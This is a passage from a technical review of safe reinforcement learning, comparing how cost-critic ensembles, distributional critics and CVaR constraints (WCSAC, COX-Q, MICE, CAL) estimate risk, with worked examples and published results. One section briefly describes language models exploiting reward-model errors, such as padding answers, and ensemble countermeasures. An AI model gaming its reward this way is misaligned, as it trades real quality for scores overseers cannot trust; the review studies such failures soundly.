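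In these experiments the ellipsoid covers 90% of the ensemble's own predictions, which is not the same as 90% confidence that it contains the true cost. If the critics predict costs between 18 and 22 and the true cost is 30, the ellipsoid can easily exclude it. Chenreddy and Delage found that 90% coverage worked better than 100% in their small test problems, probably because it removes outliers. For a safety bound, though, an outlier may be the only critic close to the true cost.

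They also point out that, without further measures, training on a common target can make the distribution collapse to a single point, in which case the spread is zero and no multiplier $k$ produces a margin. Their remedies include stopping training early and adding a random prior, both of which give the designer further influence over the size of the spread. They leave guarantees for finite data to future work.

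### Shared errors in language-model training

Developers of language models face a related problem. They train a reward model on human judgments and then train the language model to score highly on it. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing longer answers that are no better. One countermeasure is to train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their mean score minus a penalty for disagreement.

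*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which such ensembles reduced this kind of exploitation. It also cites *Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. Taking the minimum score could even do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were strongly correlated. If all the reward models overrate long answers, their scores agree, and the penalty for disagreement has no effect. A cost critic ensemble has the same weakness when the policy finds an action whose cost all the critics underestimate.

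Hahami and colleagues show that the usual rules are special cases of one formula. For costs, with the sign reversed, it is

$$\bar{Q}_C = \tau \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\hat{Q}_i/\tau}\Big).$$

A large $\tau$ gives the mean of the ensemble's predictions, and a $\tau$ close to zero gives their maximum. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean plus a variance penalty, $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

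For the five critics in the running example, the exact formula gives values between 20 and 22 for any $\tau$. The normal approximation can exceed 22, and the mean plus 7 standard deviations reaches 30. But as Hahami and colleagues point out for rewards, no distribution over the ensemble's predictions can justify a value outside their range. A designer who sets $k$ to 7 needs a justification from outside the ensemble, such as a comparison with measured costs.

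## Distributional critics: the spread of outcomes is not ignorance

A distributional critic predicts how the cumulative cost of an action varies from one episode to the next, not just its average. The prediction can be a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance, or a set of quantiles, such as the cost that 90% of episodes stay below. Either way, a single critic provides a spread that fits into the form $\mu + k\sigma$. But this $\sigma$ measures aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the margins in SafeOpt and DOPE measure how little data the agent has.

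### The average of the worst outcomes

Let $Z$ be the random cumulative cost of an action, so that the cost value $Q_C^\pi$ is its mean. The conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, or CVaR, is the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of outcomes does not exceed. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of $\alpha$ are more cautious.

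Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100. They found a similar gap in agents trained with constrained policy optimization on a simulated navigation task. With the same budget, the mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

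For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, there is an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor in front of $\sigma$ is 1.755, so a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 give $10 + 1.755 \times 5 \approx 18.8$. The factor is 0.8 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 2.67 for $\alpha = 0.01$. An ensemble's multiplier $k$ has no such derivation, but this one is correct only if the costs really follow a normal distribution.

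The policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives 62.7 instead of 100. The formula can also overestimate. An action that costs either 5 or 15 with equal probability has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, but its worst tenth averages 15, not 18.8. For any distribution, the worst tenth averages at most 3 standard deviations above the mean, so a designer could use 3 in place of 1.755 if the learned mean and standard deviation are correct.

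### How WCSAC learns a variance

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced the normal approximation to safe reinforcement learning with a separate cost signal. It adapted the approximation from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which computes CVaR from a critic's predicted distribution of future reward. WCSAC, short for worst-case soft actor critic, extends soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

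WCSAC trains one network $Q$ for the mean cost and another, $V$, for its variance. For each stored transition, the program does the following:

1. It samples an action $a'$ from the current policy in the next state and looks up the predicted mean $Q'$ and variance $V'$ for it.
2. It computes the usual target for the mean, $y_Q = c + \gamma Q'$.
3. It computes a target for the variance, $y_V = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,Q' + \gamma^2\big(V' + Q'^2\big) - Q^2$.
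4. It moves $Q$ towards $y_Q$ and $V$ towards $y_V$.
5. It inserts $Q$ and $\sqrt{V}$ into the CVaR formula and uses the result as the pessimistic cost estimate, both for improving the policy and for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier.

The variance target $y_V$ follows from the fact that variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. If the remaining cost $Z'$ has mean $Q'$ and variance $V'$, all the terms of $y_V$ except the last add up to the expected square of $c + \gamma Z'$.

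Suppose $c = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the action leads with equal probability to a state with a remaining cost of exactly 5 or one with exactly 15. Then $Q = 10$, and $V'$ is zero in both states. The two possible targets are $25 - 100 = -75$ and $225 - 100 = 125$. They average 25, which is the correct variance. If the next state were certain, the target would reduce to $\gamma^2 V'$, the discounted variance of the cost from that state onward.

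A single target can thus be negative, but the loss compares standard deviations, $(\sqrt{V} - \sqrt{y_V})^2$, and so needs the target's square root. If the program replaces $-75$ with zero before taking the root, the best fit in this example is a standard deviation of 5.6 instead of 5. More seriously, the target is also bootstrapped, so the learned variance can be wrong for the same reasons as the learned mean.

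Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in a simulated map with one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15. The table shows results from 300 test episodes, 100 for each of three training runs. The agent in the first row uses the same algorithm with an ordinary limit on mean cost.

| Constraint | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
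| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

With the mean constraint, almost all the cost came from the worst 30 episodes, and the other 270 averaged about 0.1. Only the agent trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ kept the cost of its worst tenth of episodes below 15, and it earned the least reward. Because these costs were measured rather than predicted by the critic, they are good evidence that WCSAC can reduce rare severe episodes, at least on a simple map.

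### An unvisited hazard and a well-explored gamble

Suppose the agent has never entered a corridor containing a hazard with a cost of exactly 50 on every visit. All recorded transitions nearby have zero cost, so the critic may predict a mean and standard deviation of 0 for the corridor. CVaR is then also 0, and a stricter $\alpha$ does not raise it, because $\alpha$ only changes the factor that multiplies the standard deviation.

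The predicted standard deviation of 0 is correct, because the corridor's cost is always 50. The error of 50 is entirely in the mean. A network's output far from its training data is somewhat arbitrary and could include a large spread, but nothing in the training makes this likely.

Suppose the agent has tried the action that costs 5 or 15 with equal probability a million times. The standard error of its average cost is 0.005, so almost no ignorance remains. The normal formula still adds 8.8, just as it would after ten tries with the same estimated spread, whereas DOPE's margin would have almost disappeared. If the designer wants to limit expected cost to 12, the added 8.8 rules out an action whose mean is almost certainly 10. Ruling it out is right if the limit of 12 applies instead to the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, because that average is 15.

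A tail constraint therefore protects against known randomness. If the learned distribution of episode costs is correct, keeping CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ below 25 ensures that the mean is below 25 and that at most 10% of episodes cost more than 25. It does not cap the cost of a single episode. One episode in a hundred could cost nearly 250 if the rest cost nothing. The constraint also does not protect against hazards missing from the data.

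The margin can still cover an estimation error by coincidence. In the running example, the critic's estimate is 10 too low. If the critic also learns a standard deviation of 20, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ adds 16, which more than covers the error. This may be one reason tail constraints often reduce violations of an ordinary budget. In a task without randomness, the same error would get no margin.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), who developed WCSAC, make the same distinction in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. They relate CVaR to the randomness of the environment and the policy, and contrast this with the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which concerns uncertainty about the value estimate. They leave the use of epistemic uncertainty to future work.

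### When the learned tail is wrong

The 2022 paper also replaces the normal distribution with an implicit quantile network, which takes a level $u$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile of the cost. At $u = 0.9$, the basic training loss penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large overestimate, so the best prediction is above 90% of the targets. The targets are again bootstrapped. To estimate CVaR, the program averages the predicted quantiles at random levels between $1-\alpha$ and 1.

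A toy problem isolates the effect of the cost distribution's shape. A spy leaves traces on each mission, which count as the cost, and has to retire after five missions if those missions yield too little information. Total costs therefore form two separate clusters. With a limit of 15, the Gaussian version of WCSAC met its constraint for $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 1, but increasingly exceeded it for smaller $\alpha$. The quantile version met it for every $\alpha$ tested.

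In two harder Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of episodes had average costs of 38.3 and 63.0 for the normal version and 22.6 and 20.1 for the quantile version. The quantile version also earned less reward, 9.2 compared with 19.5 in the first task and 0.6 compared with 7.1 in the second, where it hardly accomplished anything.

During training, the normal version's Lagrange multiplier soon settled at a small value in both tasks. Yang and colleagues infer that the algorithm "mistakenly takes the policy as safe". The wrong distribution shape cannot fully explain this. In the first task the actual mean cost was 37.2, above the limit of 25, and the normal formula never gives less than the estimated mean, so an accurate estimate of the mean would have revealed the violation. Part of the mismatch may come from discounting, because the program converts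 the limit to a discounted one by assuming equal costs at every step. But a learned variance cannot reveal an error in the estimated mean.

Tetteh and Fleming tested a reimplementation of the normal version with $\alpha = 0.1$ on four simulated robots that must stay below a speed limit. For two of them, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes was 34.3 and 179.8, above the cost limit of 25. The other two were within the cost limit on this measure, but one earned a reward of −683, while the better methods earned more than 2,600. The test used a fixed multiplier of 5, while Tetteh and Fleming's own method used 20 to 30 on the same tasks, so the violations may be due to too little weight on cost rather than a poor estimate of the tail.

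Their own method averages the highest quarter of the predicted cost quantiles. On two of the robots, they compared it with a variant that averages all the quantiles, which amounts to using the mean. Both kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run, so the tail estimate was not needed to make these agents safe. In navigation tasks with many hazards, quantile critics did not keep the worst tenth within the limit. It still averaged more than five times the limit, even as a higher penalty on cost drove reward towards zero. The critics' errors may only partly explain this, since hazards can lie where the robot has to go.

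### COX-Q: disagreement between quantile critics

An ensemble of distributional critics can represent both kinds of uncertainty. The spread of the quantiles within each critic shows how much outcomes vary by chance, and disagreement between critics about the same quantile indicates a lack of data. The COX-Q algorithm from Li, Kooij and Spaan's *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses this design, with five cost critics that predict 25 or 32 quantiles each.

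For each quantile level $m$, the program computes the mean $\hat\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_m$ across the five critics. It then averages over the upper quantiles, about half of them:

$$\hat{Q}_C^{\text{low}} = \operatorname{mean}_{m\,\in\,\text{upper half}}\big(\hat\mu_m - \beta_c\,\hat\sigma_m\big).$$

The minus sign makes this a low estimate of the tail cost. If the critics' tail averages are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and the ordering is the same at every level, then $\beta_c = 3$ gives an estimate of 15.8. Disagreement lowers an action's estimated cost, which encourages the agent to try it and collect the missing data. The ensemble methods in the previous section instead treat disagreement as a reason to avoid the action.

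COX-Q limits this optimism in three ways. If the estimated cost already exceeds the limit, COX-Q shifts the exploratory action only in a direction that does not raise the low cost estimate or reduce the optimistic reward estimate. It also shortens the shift so that the critics' mean cost estimate does not cross the limit. If the limit is 25, the estimate is 20 and each unit of shift adds 2 to the estimate, the shift can be at most 2.5 units. Finally, it reduces the largest allowed shift if recent observed costs are too high. Li and colleagues state that the first two limits assume accurate cost estimates. If the true cost in the example is 30, COX-Q permits a shift that it should block.

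The truncation in truncated quantile critics is a separate source of pessimism. The program pools the quantiles of all five cost critics and discards some of the lowest. Dropping the lowest of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, for example, raises the average from 20 to 25. Li and colleagues truncate the cost quantiles only in the speed-limit tasks. In navigation, where costs are rare, they found that truncation could slow learning, and they train the policy on a CVaR-based upper estimate instead.

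Li and colleagues tested COX-Q with ten training runs on each of four robots with speed limits and five navigation tasks, and one run on each of three driving scenarios. In the speed-limit tasks, test costs quickly fell to almost zero, and costs during data collection stayed near or below the cost limit. In navigation, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agent exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. They conclude that this underestimation, rather than the exploration rule, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare.

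The driving results allow a comparison with the method of Wu and colleagues, which adds ensemble disagreement to the cost estimate. ORAC, the other method in the table, explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. The test columns count collisions in 2,000 episodes, and the training columns count collisions and departures from the road.

| Scenario | Wu et al., test | ORAC, test | COX-Q, test | Wu et al., training | ORAC, training | COX-Q, training |
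|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 97 | 99 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 18 | 12 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 28 | 21 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had about half as many accidents as ORAC during training, or fewer, and similar or fewer collisions in the test. ORAC's low number of collisions in the overtaking scenario is misleading because it ran out of time in 887 episodes. The pessimistic method of Wu and colleagues had the fewest training accidents in all three scenarios but more collisions afterwards. With one training run per scenario, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

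Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the reliability of its epistemic uncertainty estimates. Because the program mixes the quantiles of all the critics, the critics receive similar corrections and may agree even on actions barely represented in the data. For the unvisited corridor, all five critics could predict zero cost with no spread of either kind. Shared targets can cause a similar collapse in ordinary ensembles, and Li and colleagues suggest random priors as a remedy.

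### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) also combines a distributional cost critic with an ensemble, but the ensemble, three pairs of critics, estimates reward. Each training step adds random noise to the reward critics' weights, a technique known as Langevin dynamics, so that they settle on different plausible solutions.

The cost critic is a single implicit quantile network trained without this noise. The spread of its quantiles therefore represents only randomness in outcomes, and the agent has no measure of its ignorance about cost. Keswani and colleagues tried adding the noise to the cost critic, but this destabilized the quantiles and led to constraint violations. The multiplier responds to the CVaR of actual costs in recent episodes, so it can correct for a critic that underestimates cost, but only after the high-cost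 episodes have happened.

On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest mean cost in seven, including one tie. Keswani and colleagues report cost reductions of 19–63% in the speed-limit tasks. These figures match a comparison with the next-best method in four tasks, where the smallest reduction was from 15.4 to 12.5, for the hopping robot, and the largest was from 13.9 to 5.1. Each result averages five training runs, and the reported standard errors are large, such as 23.4 for the hopping robot's mean of 12.5. None of the four reductions exceeds two standard errors of the difference, so they are weak evidence that the method is safer than the best alternative in each task. In a driving simulator, no method met the cost limit of 0.1, but this one had the lowest average cost.

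The paper also proves a bound on the error of the tail estimate. If $\hat{Z}$ is the learned distribution, then

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat{Z})\big| \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}, \qquad \delta^2 = \int_0^1 \big(F_Z^{-1}(u) - F_{\hat{Z}}^{-1}(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

Here $\delta$ is the typical error of the predicted quantiles. In the worst case, all of the squared error lies in the tail. The tail is a fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution, so the mean squared error there is $\delta^2/\alpha$, and the error of the tail average is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. With $\delta = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is 15.8. If the estimated CVaR is 25, the true CVaR is then guaranteed only to be at most 40.8.

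The theorem needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires a known bound on $\delta$, which depends on the true distribution. To guarantee a true CVaR of at most 25 in this example, the designer would have to lower the limit to 9.2. Keswani and colleagues keep the limit at 25 because nobody can compute $\delta$ and they treat the critic's low training loss as a sign that $\delta$ is small.

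The training loss cannot support this conclusion, because it only measures consistency with bootstrapped targets for transitions in the replay buffer. The unvisited corridor adds nothing to the loss, yet if the critic predicts zero for it, $\delta$ is 50 and the theorem's error bound is 158. The loss also depends on how random the outcomes are, so even perfect quantiles have a positive loss if costs vary.

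Another theorem bounds the probability that the cost exceeds the limit, assuming the tail follows a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values. The printed formula uses $\alpha$ in the opposite sense from the rest of the paper. With a consistent definition, an exponential tail and $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability is at most 3.7%, compared with 10% without any assumption about the tail's shape. Both bounds hold only if the *true* CVaR is within the limit, so they depend on the same unknown error.

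Tetteh and Fleming point out that the benchmark tables for this method give mean costs, not tail costs. Li and colleagues compare COX-Q's cost estimates with recorded episodes in navigation, but measure only average bias. The two WCSAC papers measure the actual tail but don't compare it with the predicted one. Yet quantiles are easier to check than expected costs, because each episode provides a direct test. If a critic predicts a 90% quantile of 40 for a given state and action, about nine in ten episodes that continue from there under the same policy should have a discounted cost of at most 40.

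## Cost underestimation and uncertainty-penalized Lagrangians

The underestimation that Li and colleagues saw in COX-Q's critics is common in safe reinforcement learning, because a policy optimized for low estimated costs tends to favor actions whose costs the critic has underestimated. Some methods try to offset this by adding cost near known accidents, and others by adding ensemble disagreement to the estimate that controls the Lagrange multiplier.

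### How minimizing a noisy estimate lowers it

Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the ten is on average 1.54 too low. The critic therefore underestimates the cost of a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate, even though this choice doesn't change the true cost.

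Bootstrapping passes this error on to earlier states. If the same selection happens at every backup with fresh errors, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the critic's average error $b$ eventually satisfies

$$b = 0.9\,(b - 1.54), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx -13.9.$$

The error is 1.4 after the first round, 2.6 after the second, and approaches 14. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is 152. Real errors are usually smaller. If one action clearly has the lowest cost, the policy nearly always picks it and there is little bias. Some of the noise also averages out over many training steps.

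The policy also cares about reward, so the multiplier $\lambda$ affects how strongly it selects for low cost estimates. Suppose the ten actions' rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy picks the action with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated cost. The expected error of the chosen action is then

$$-1.54\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}.$$

This is zero for $\lambda = 0$, $-1.09$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $-1.46$ for $\lambda = 3$. So when a violation raises the multiplier, the policy favors underestimated actions more strongly.

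Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the selection effect for rewards in 1993. Wu and colleagues apply it to costs, as do Gao, Ding and colleagues in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Deep methods usually follow the critic's slope instead of comparing a list of actions, and Gao and colleagues adapt an argument for this case. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small step that lowers the estimated cost, and $\pi$ the policy after a small step that lowers the true cost. On average over states,

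$$\hat{Q}_C(\hat\pi) \le \hat{Q}_C(\pi) \le Q_C(\pi) \le Q_C(\hat\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ does better on the estimate, and the last because $\pi$ does better on the true cost. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of $\pi$. A large enough margin makes this assumption false, which is why one is added.

### Why the multiplier needs the right level

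The multiplier depends on the level of the cost estimates, not just on how they rank the actions. If a cost critic underestimates every action by 10, the multiplier stops rising once the estimated cost reaches the budget. With a budget of 25, the true cost then settles at 35. If the critic instead overestimates every action by 3, the true cost settles at 22, and the agent leaves part of its budget unused.

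When the estimated cost is near the budget, a small error can sharply change the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the multiplier minimizes $\lambda(d - \hat{J}_C)$. With a budget of $d = 25$, the best $\lambda$ is zero if the estimated cost is 24.9 and as large as the program allows if it is 25.1. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a bang-bang response and notes that it occurs even with exact cost estimates. Updating $\lambda$ gradually makes the switch less abrupt but does not eliminate it.

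### Extra cost near remembered accidents

Gao and colleagues measured the bias of cost estimates in constrained policy optimization and in PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier using the size, running total and trend of the budget violation. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found that the critics consistently underestimated cost throughout training. Both methods learn only from the current policy's data, so old data in a replay buffer cannot be the only cause of underestimation.

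Their remedy, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), works as follows:

1. The program stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, in compressed form.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an intrinsic cost, $c^I = \sqrt{\sum_i \xi/(\ell_i^2 + \xi)}$, where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them and $\xi = 0.001$.
3. It trains the critic on the target $c + \beta c^I + \gamma \hat{Q}_C(s',a')$.
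4. It compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost of sampled episodes, and raises the weight $\beta$ if the estimate was too low or reduces it if it was too high.

If all ten stored states are at a distance of 0.1, the intrinsic cost before normalization is 0.95. If they are all at a distance of 1, it is 0.1. MICE is therefore pessimistic near places where the agent has already incurred costs. DOPE's margin, by contrast, is largest where the agent has never been. In the unvisited corridor from the previous section, MICE would add almost nothing unless the corridor resembled a known hazard.

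Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks with speed limits, using a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds. MICE reduced violations considerably in navigation and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in the speed-limit tasks, with rewards mostly similar to or better than the baselines'. They also measured the critic's bias again, and it approached zero. This is better evidence than low violations alone because it compares the estimates with measured costs. Each comparison takes up to a million steps, a tenth of a training run, so it is practical only in a simulator.

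The location of the added cost matters as well as its size. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions alike, so it does not help the policy tell them apart. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and they attribute the rest to the correlation between the two networks.

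The theory behind MICE gives less support. One theorem guarantees that its estimates converge to the true optimal costs, but only if the critic is stored as a table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. The proof also requires the added cost to vanish, so the formula for $\beta$ contains a factor $\gamma^n$, where $n$ counts the updates. As printed, this formula shrinks the correction even if the critic still underestimates costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500.

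A second theorem limits the cost of each updated policy to $d - I + D$, where $I$ is the discounted sum of the added costs and $D$ is the same term as in the theorem for the conservative critic. With the same published settings, $D$ is again about 140 if the largest average cost advantage is 0.1. If the added cost is at most 1 per step, $I$ is at most 100, so the theorem cannot guarantee a cost below 65 for a budget of $d = 25$.

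### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

Wu and colleagues' Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) estimates cost as the mean of several critics' predictions plus $k$ standard deviations. It uses this estimate both to train the policy and to update the multiplier. Each critic learns from its own target, so the margin cannot become negative in the way Ghasemipour and colleagues described.

Such a margin can offset the selection effect if the critics' errors are independent. With six such critics and the same ten equally costly actions, averaging the critics reduces the expected error of the lowest estimate from 1.54 to 0.63. Adding half the standard deviation across critics leaves the lowest estimate about 0.2 too low, and adding the full standard deviation makes it about 0.1 too high, so a modest $k$ is enough for this single choice. If the critics share all their errors, however, they never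 disagree, and the lowest estimate is 1.54 too low for any $k$.

CAL also adds a quadratic term to the training objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}_R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar{Q}_C] - d\big) - \frac{\rho}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar{Q}_C] - d\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat{Q}_R$ is the estimated reward, $\bar{Q}_C$ is the pessimistic cost estimate and $\rho$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The formula applies as long as $\lambda > \rho\,(d - \mathbb{E}[\bar{Q}_C])$. Otherwise the policy maximizes reward alone. In effect, the policy update uses the weight

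$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(\mathbb{E}[\bar{Q}_C] - d)\big)$$

in place of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$, $\rho = 10$ and a budget of 25, the weight is 30 at an estimated cost of 26 and 10 at an estimated cost of 24. At 23 or below, it is zero.

The weight $\tilde\lambda$ responds immediately to the current estimate, while $\lambda$ changes gradually. The immediate response dampens the swings that occur when the multiplier is still high after the policy has become safe, or still low after it has become unsafe. Without the quadratic term, Wu and colleagues saw severe oscillations that reduced reward and led to violations. A very large $\rho$ slowed the improvement in reward.

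The faster response also makes errors in the estimate matter more. For the five critics in the running example, $k = 2$ gives an estimate of 22.8, so the weight on cost falls to zero, whereas the true cost of 30 would give a weight of 70. Wu and colleagues prove that, close to a local optimum and with a large enough $\rho$, the policy and the multiplier change more and more slowly. This optimum meets the budget according to $\bar{Q}_C$, so the theorem concerns the stability of training rather than the true cost.

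### A margin that shrinks as the policy settles

Pessimism normally costs reward, but Wu and colleagues argue that CAL's pessimism fades when it is no longer needed. Their argument has three steps:

1. The quadratic term keeps the policy close to a local optimum.
2. New data therefore comes mostly from the situations that this policy encounters.
3. With more data there, the critics' mean approaches the true cost and their disagreement approaches zero, so the policy can use more of the budget.

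More data can reduce disagreement among the critics without making them more accurate, because they can share the same errors. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the pessimistic estimate with measured costs on Hopper, a one-legged running robot, and PointButton2, a navigation task with obstacles. The disagreement decayed towards zero and the estimate approached the measured cost. This suggests that in these two tasks the critics became more accurate on the states and actions the policy usually visits. The comparison covers average costs under the current policy, so it provides little evidence about the critics' accuracy on actions that a settled policy has stopped trying.

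Wu and colleagues describe their estimate as an approximate upper bound "with high confidence", but they note in a footnote that, in the same comparison, it did not overestimate the cost on PointButton2 early in training. They attribute this to the task's sparse costs, which are harder to learn. The safety margin should be largest at this stage, but critics trained on very few nonzero costs can all predict values near zero, so their disagreement adds little margin.

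The value of $k$ also limits the confidence one can claim. CAL uses $k = 0.5$ on most tasks. If the ensemble's spread were a calibrated normal standard deviation, the true cost for a single state and action would lie below the estimate 69% of the time with $k = 0.5$ and 98% of the time with $k = 2$.

### What the ablations show

Wu and colleagues varied $k$ from 0 to 2 on Hopper, PointButton2 and CarButton1, another navigation task. Larger values generally lowered costs in both training and testing, but could also reduce reward. With $k = 0$, violations were much more frequent, and on the two navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. This is stronger evidence for the margin than Bharadhwaj and colleagues have for their penalty, because Wu and colleagues changed only the size of the margin.

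The number of critics mattered less. Larger ensembles generally had lower costs, but the benefit was small on Hopper and PointButton2 and clearer on CarButton2, a harder task. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) similarly tests a later augmented-Lagrangian method with 1 to 16 critics. More critics stabilized the cost estimates and lowered training cost, but the method was already stable and safe with one. A single critic has no ensemble disagreement to add to its cost estimate, so part of an ensemble's benefit may come from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism.

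CAL also outperformed three other off-policy methods on nine simulated tasks when data was limited. In most tasks it made 20 training updates per step, more than the default for the other methods. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the other methods with more updates on two tasks. The extra updates improved their rewards but not their compliance with the cost limit, so CAL's advantage in safety does not come from extra updates alone.

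### Four weeks of advertising bids

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a program bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. The aim was to maximize the advertisers' total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on spending. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The program updated its bidding policy only between weeks.

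The competitors were WCSAC; CVPO, which separates the policy update from the multiplier; CUP, which projects each new policy back towards the constraint; and a PID Lagrangian. The table gives the percentage of return-target violations in each week and the total payments in normalized units.

| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Payments, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 30.55% | 23.04% | 18.15% | 17.26% | 1,464 |
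| CUP | 31.86% | 22.63% | 20.88% | 19.50% | 705 |
| CVPO | 31.66% | 23.44% | 21.38% | 20.52% | 543 |
| WCSAC | 30.43% | 25.51% | 22.57% | 22.70% | 392 |
| PID Lagrangian | 32.30% | 25.77% | 23.12% | 23.07% | 561 |

CAL had the lowest violation rate in the last two weeks, though WCSAC was slightly better in the first week and CUP in the second. The difference in payments was larger, with CAL's twice those of the next-best method. The trial is good evidence that CAL can be useful outside a simulator, at least where a violation costs money and injures nobody. It does not support treating the estimate as an upper bound, since more than a sixth of the targets were still violated in week 4. The trial had no version with $k = 0$, so it does not show how much the margin contributed.

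### The same bound without new data

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use the mean plus $k$ standard deviations in offline learning. Their program first trains a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to imitate the actions in the recorded data. It then trains a simpler policy that stays close to this model, and compares the pessimistic cost estimate with the budget to decide what to improve:

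- If the estimate is well below the budget, the update aims only at reward.
- If it is well above the budget, the update aims only at lower cost.
- In between, the program combines both directions and removes the parts that work against each other.

An underestimate of cost can therefore let the program keep optimizing for reward while the policy is over budget. As an additional precaution, the critics' training loss includes a term, similar to the conservative penalty, that raises the estimated costs of the policy's own actions.

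CAL's argument for a shrinking margin does not apply in this setting. The agent collects no new data, so the critics cannot become more accurate as the policy settles, and there are no measured episode costs to reveal a mistake before deployment.

The method nevertheless stayed within the cost limit on all four simulated robots with speed limits, with costs of 0.89, 0.00, 0.79 and 0.30, where 1 is the limit. None of the six competing methods stayed within the limit on all four. The main ablations vary the cost limit and the pull towards the recorded behavior, so they do not isolate the effect of the bound.

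Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the policy's cost, but the bound does not involve the ensemble. It is the cost of the recorded behavior plus a term that grows as the new policy departs from that behavior. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, this term is at least 1,414. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for much smaller departures.

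### Correcting the critic through the multiplier

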